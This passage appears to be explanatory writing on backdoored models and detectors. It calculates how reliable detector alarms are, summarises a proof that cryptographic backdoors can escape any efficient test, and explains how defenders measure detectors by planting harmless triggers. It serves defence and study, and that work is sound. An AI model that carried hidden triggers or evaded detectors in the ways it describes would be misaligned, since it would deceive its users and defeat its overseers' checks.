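πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a repository holds 100,000 models and one in 1,000 is backdoored, though nobody knows the real share. A detector with a detection rate of 88% would catch 88 of the 100 backdoored models. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a single model that already has a one-in-ten chance of being backdoored, perhaps because it comes from an unknown uploader and has given some odd answers.

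| False-alarm rate | False alarms in the repository | Share of the repository's alarms that are true | Chance that the suspect is backdoored after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% | 99% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% | 91% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 21% | 20,979 | 0.4% | 32% |

A repository that removed every flagged model would mostly remove clean ones, even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It could instead use the alarms to decide which models to examine further. If the detector supplies a candidate trigger, checking it takes only a few dozen prompts. The repository would have 1,087 models to check at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and more than 21,000, about a fifth of its models, at 21%.

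An alarm on the single suspect is much more likely to be correct because that model was already more suspicious. If the scan finds nothing, the chance that the model is backdoored falls from 10% to 1.3% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and to 1.7% at a rate of 21%. The false-alarm rate therefore has little effect on how reassuring a clean result is, which depends mostly on the detection rate.

The detection rate is the figure most likely to be too high for a real model. Chance alone could explain a gap of several points, since a result of 36 out of 41 (88%) is compatible with a true rate as low as 76%. Backdoors of kinds the developers didn't test could cause a larger gap. Suppose the detector finds 88% of backdoors of the kinds tested and none of the others, and the tested kinds make up only half of the backdoors the model might plausibly have. Its detection rate is then 44%, and a clean scan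 lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 10% to about 6%.

All these figures apply to attackers who ignore the detector. An attacker who trains a model against a known detector can often evade it much more successfully.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors would not help with some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves the loan. The paper proves two results about whether the bank could discover the backdoor, one for each kind of access to the classifier.

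The first result applies when the bank can only send inputs to the classifier and see the outputs. The firm can use a digital signature scheme, a cryptographic method for verifying that a message is genuine, to add a backdoor to any classifier. Without the secret key, no efficient test (one whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. This guarantee does not cover cases where the bank can also inspect the weights.

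The second result covers a bank that has the weights and even the training data, but the proof applies only to two simple types of model, those built on random features of the input and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from one trained without tampering.

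Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography and related fields, that certain mathematical problems have no fast solution. They rule out a universal detector that would clear any classifier from an untrusted trainer. They don't show that a backdoor learned from poisoned data is undetectable, because in both constructions the attacker controls training and doesn't need to change the data. Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning would probably fail to meet their strict standard for undetectability, since spectral methods can detect it. Their second proof also doesn't cover large language models.

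They also discuss defences that don't require detection. If the bank supplied the random numbers and the firm proved that it had followed the agreed method, the second kind of attack would fail. But the proofs would take considerably more computing than the training itself, and they work only when the bank already knows which training method it wants.

### Measuring a detector on one's own models

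A training defender can measure false alarms without relying on benchmark figures. They can fine-tune the same base model several times on trusted data, using their usual settings, and run the detector on each resulting model. Hughes and colleagues trained matched clean models like these for their benchmark.

A few clean runs can reveal that a detector raises false alarms constantly, but not much more. Five runs without an alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 45%. If the detector gives a score instead of a yes or no, the defender can learn more by comparing the suspect model's score with those of the clean runs. If the suspect is also clean and comparable to k clean runs, it has a 1/(k + 1) chance of scoring highest. Such a suspect would therefore outscore all of 19 clean runs only one time in 20. Training 19 extra models may be practical for a small LoRA adapter, but not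 for a large model trained from scratch.

The defender can measure the detection rate by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model that nobody will deploy. For example, 250 of 100,000 training examples could pair a random string as the trigger with a meaningless sentence as the payload. Before running the detector, the defender has to confirm that the backdoor works, because otherwise there is nothing to find. Whoever runs the detector should not know the trigger. TrojAI enforced this by having teams submit their software to a server, which ran it on models the teams had never seen.

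Kim and Lee planted triggers of this kind to disable an attacker's backdoor. They added four two-letter strings to the training data, each in 1% of the examples and followed by its own nonsense sentence. They then trained the model to ignore all four, which also disabled the attacker's backdoor. They attribute this to the model merging the planted backdoors with the attacker's. If they are right, planting a trigger in the real run could change the backdoor the defender is looking for, which is another reason to use a separate copy.

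A perfect score on a few planted triggers leaves some doubt, since finding ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate of 74%. The score also applies only to backdoors similar to the planted ones. Insecure code varies from one answer to the next, so a defender worried about it should plant a payload that does too, and should try a topic or a writing style as the trigger as well as a string. If the detector misses one of these backdoors in the test copy, a clean scan of the real model is not good evidence that it lacks that kind of backdoor.
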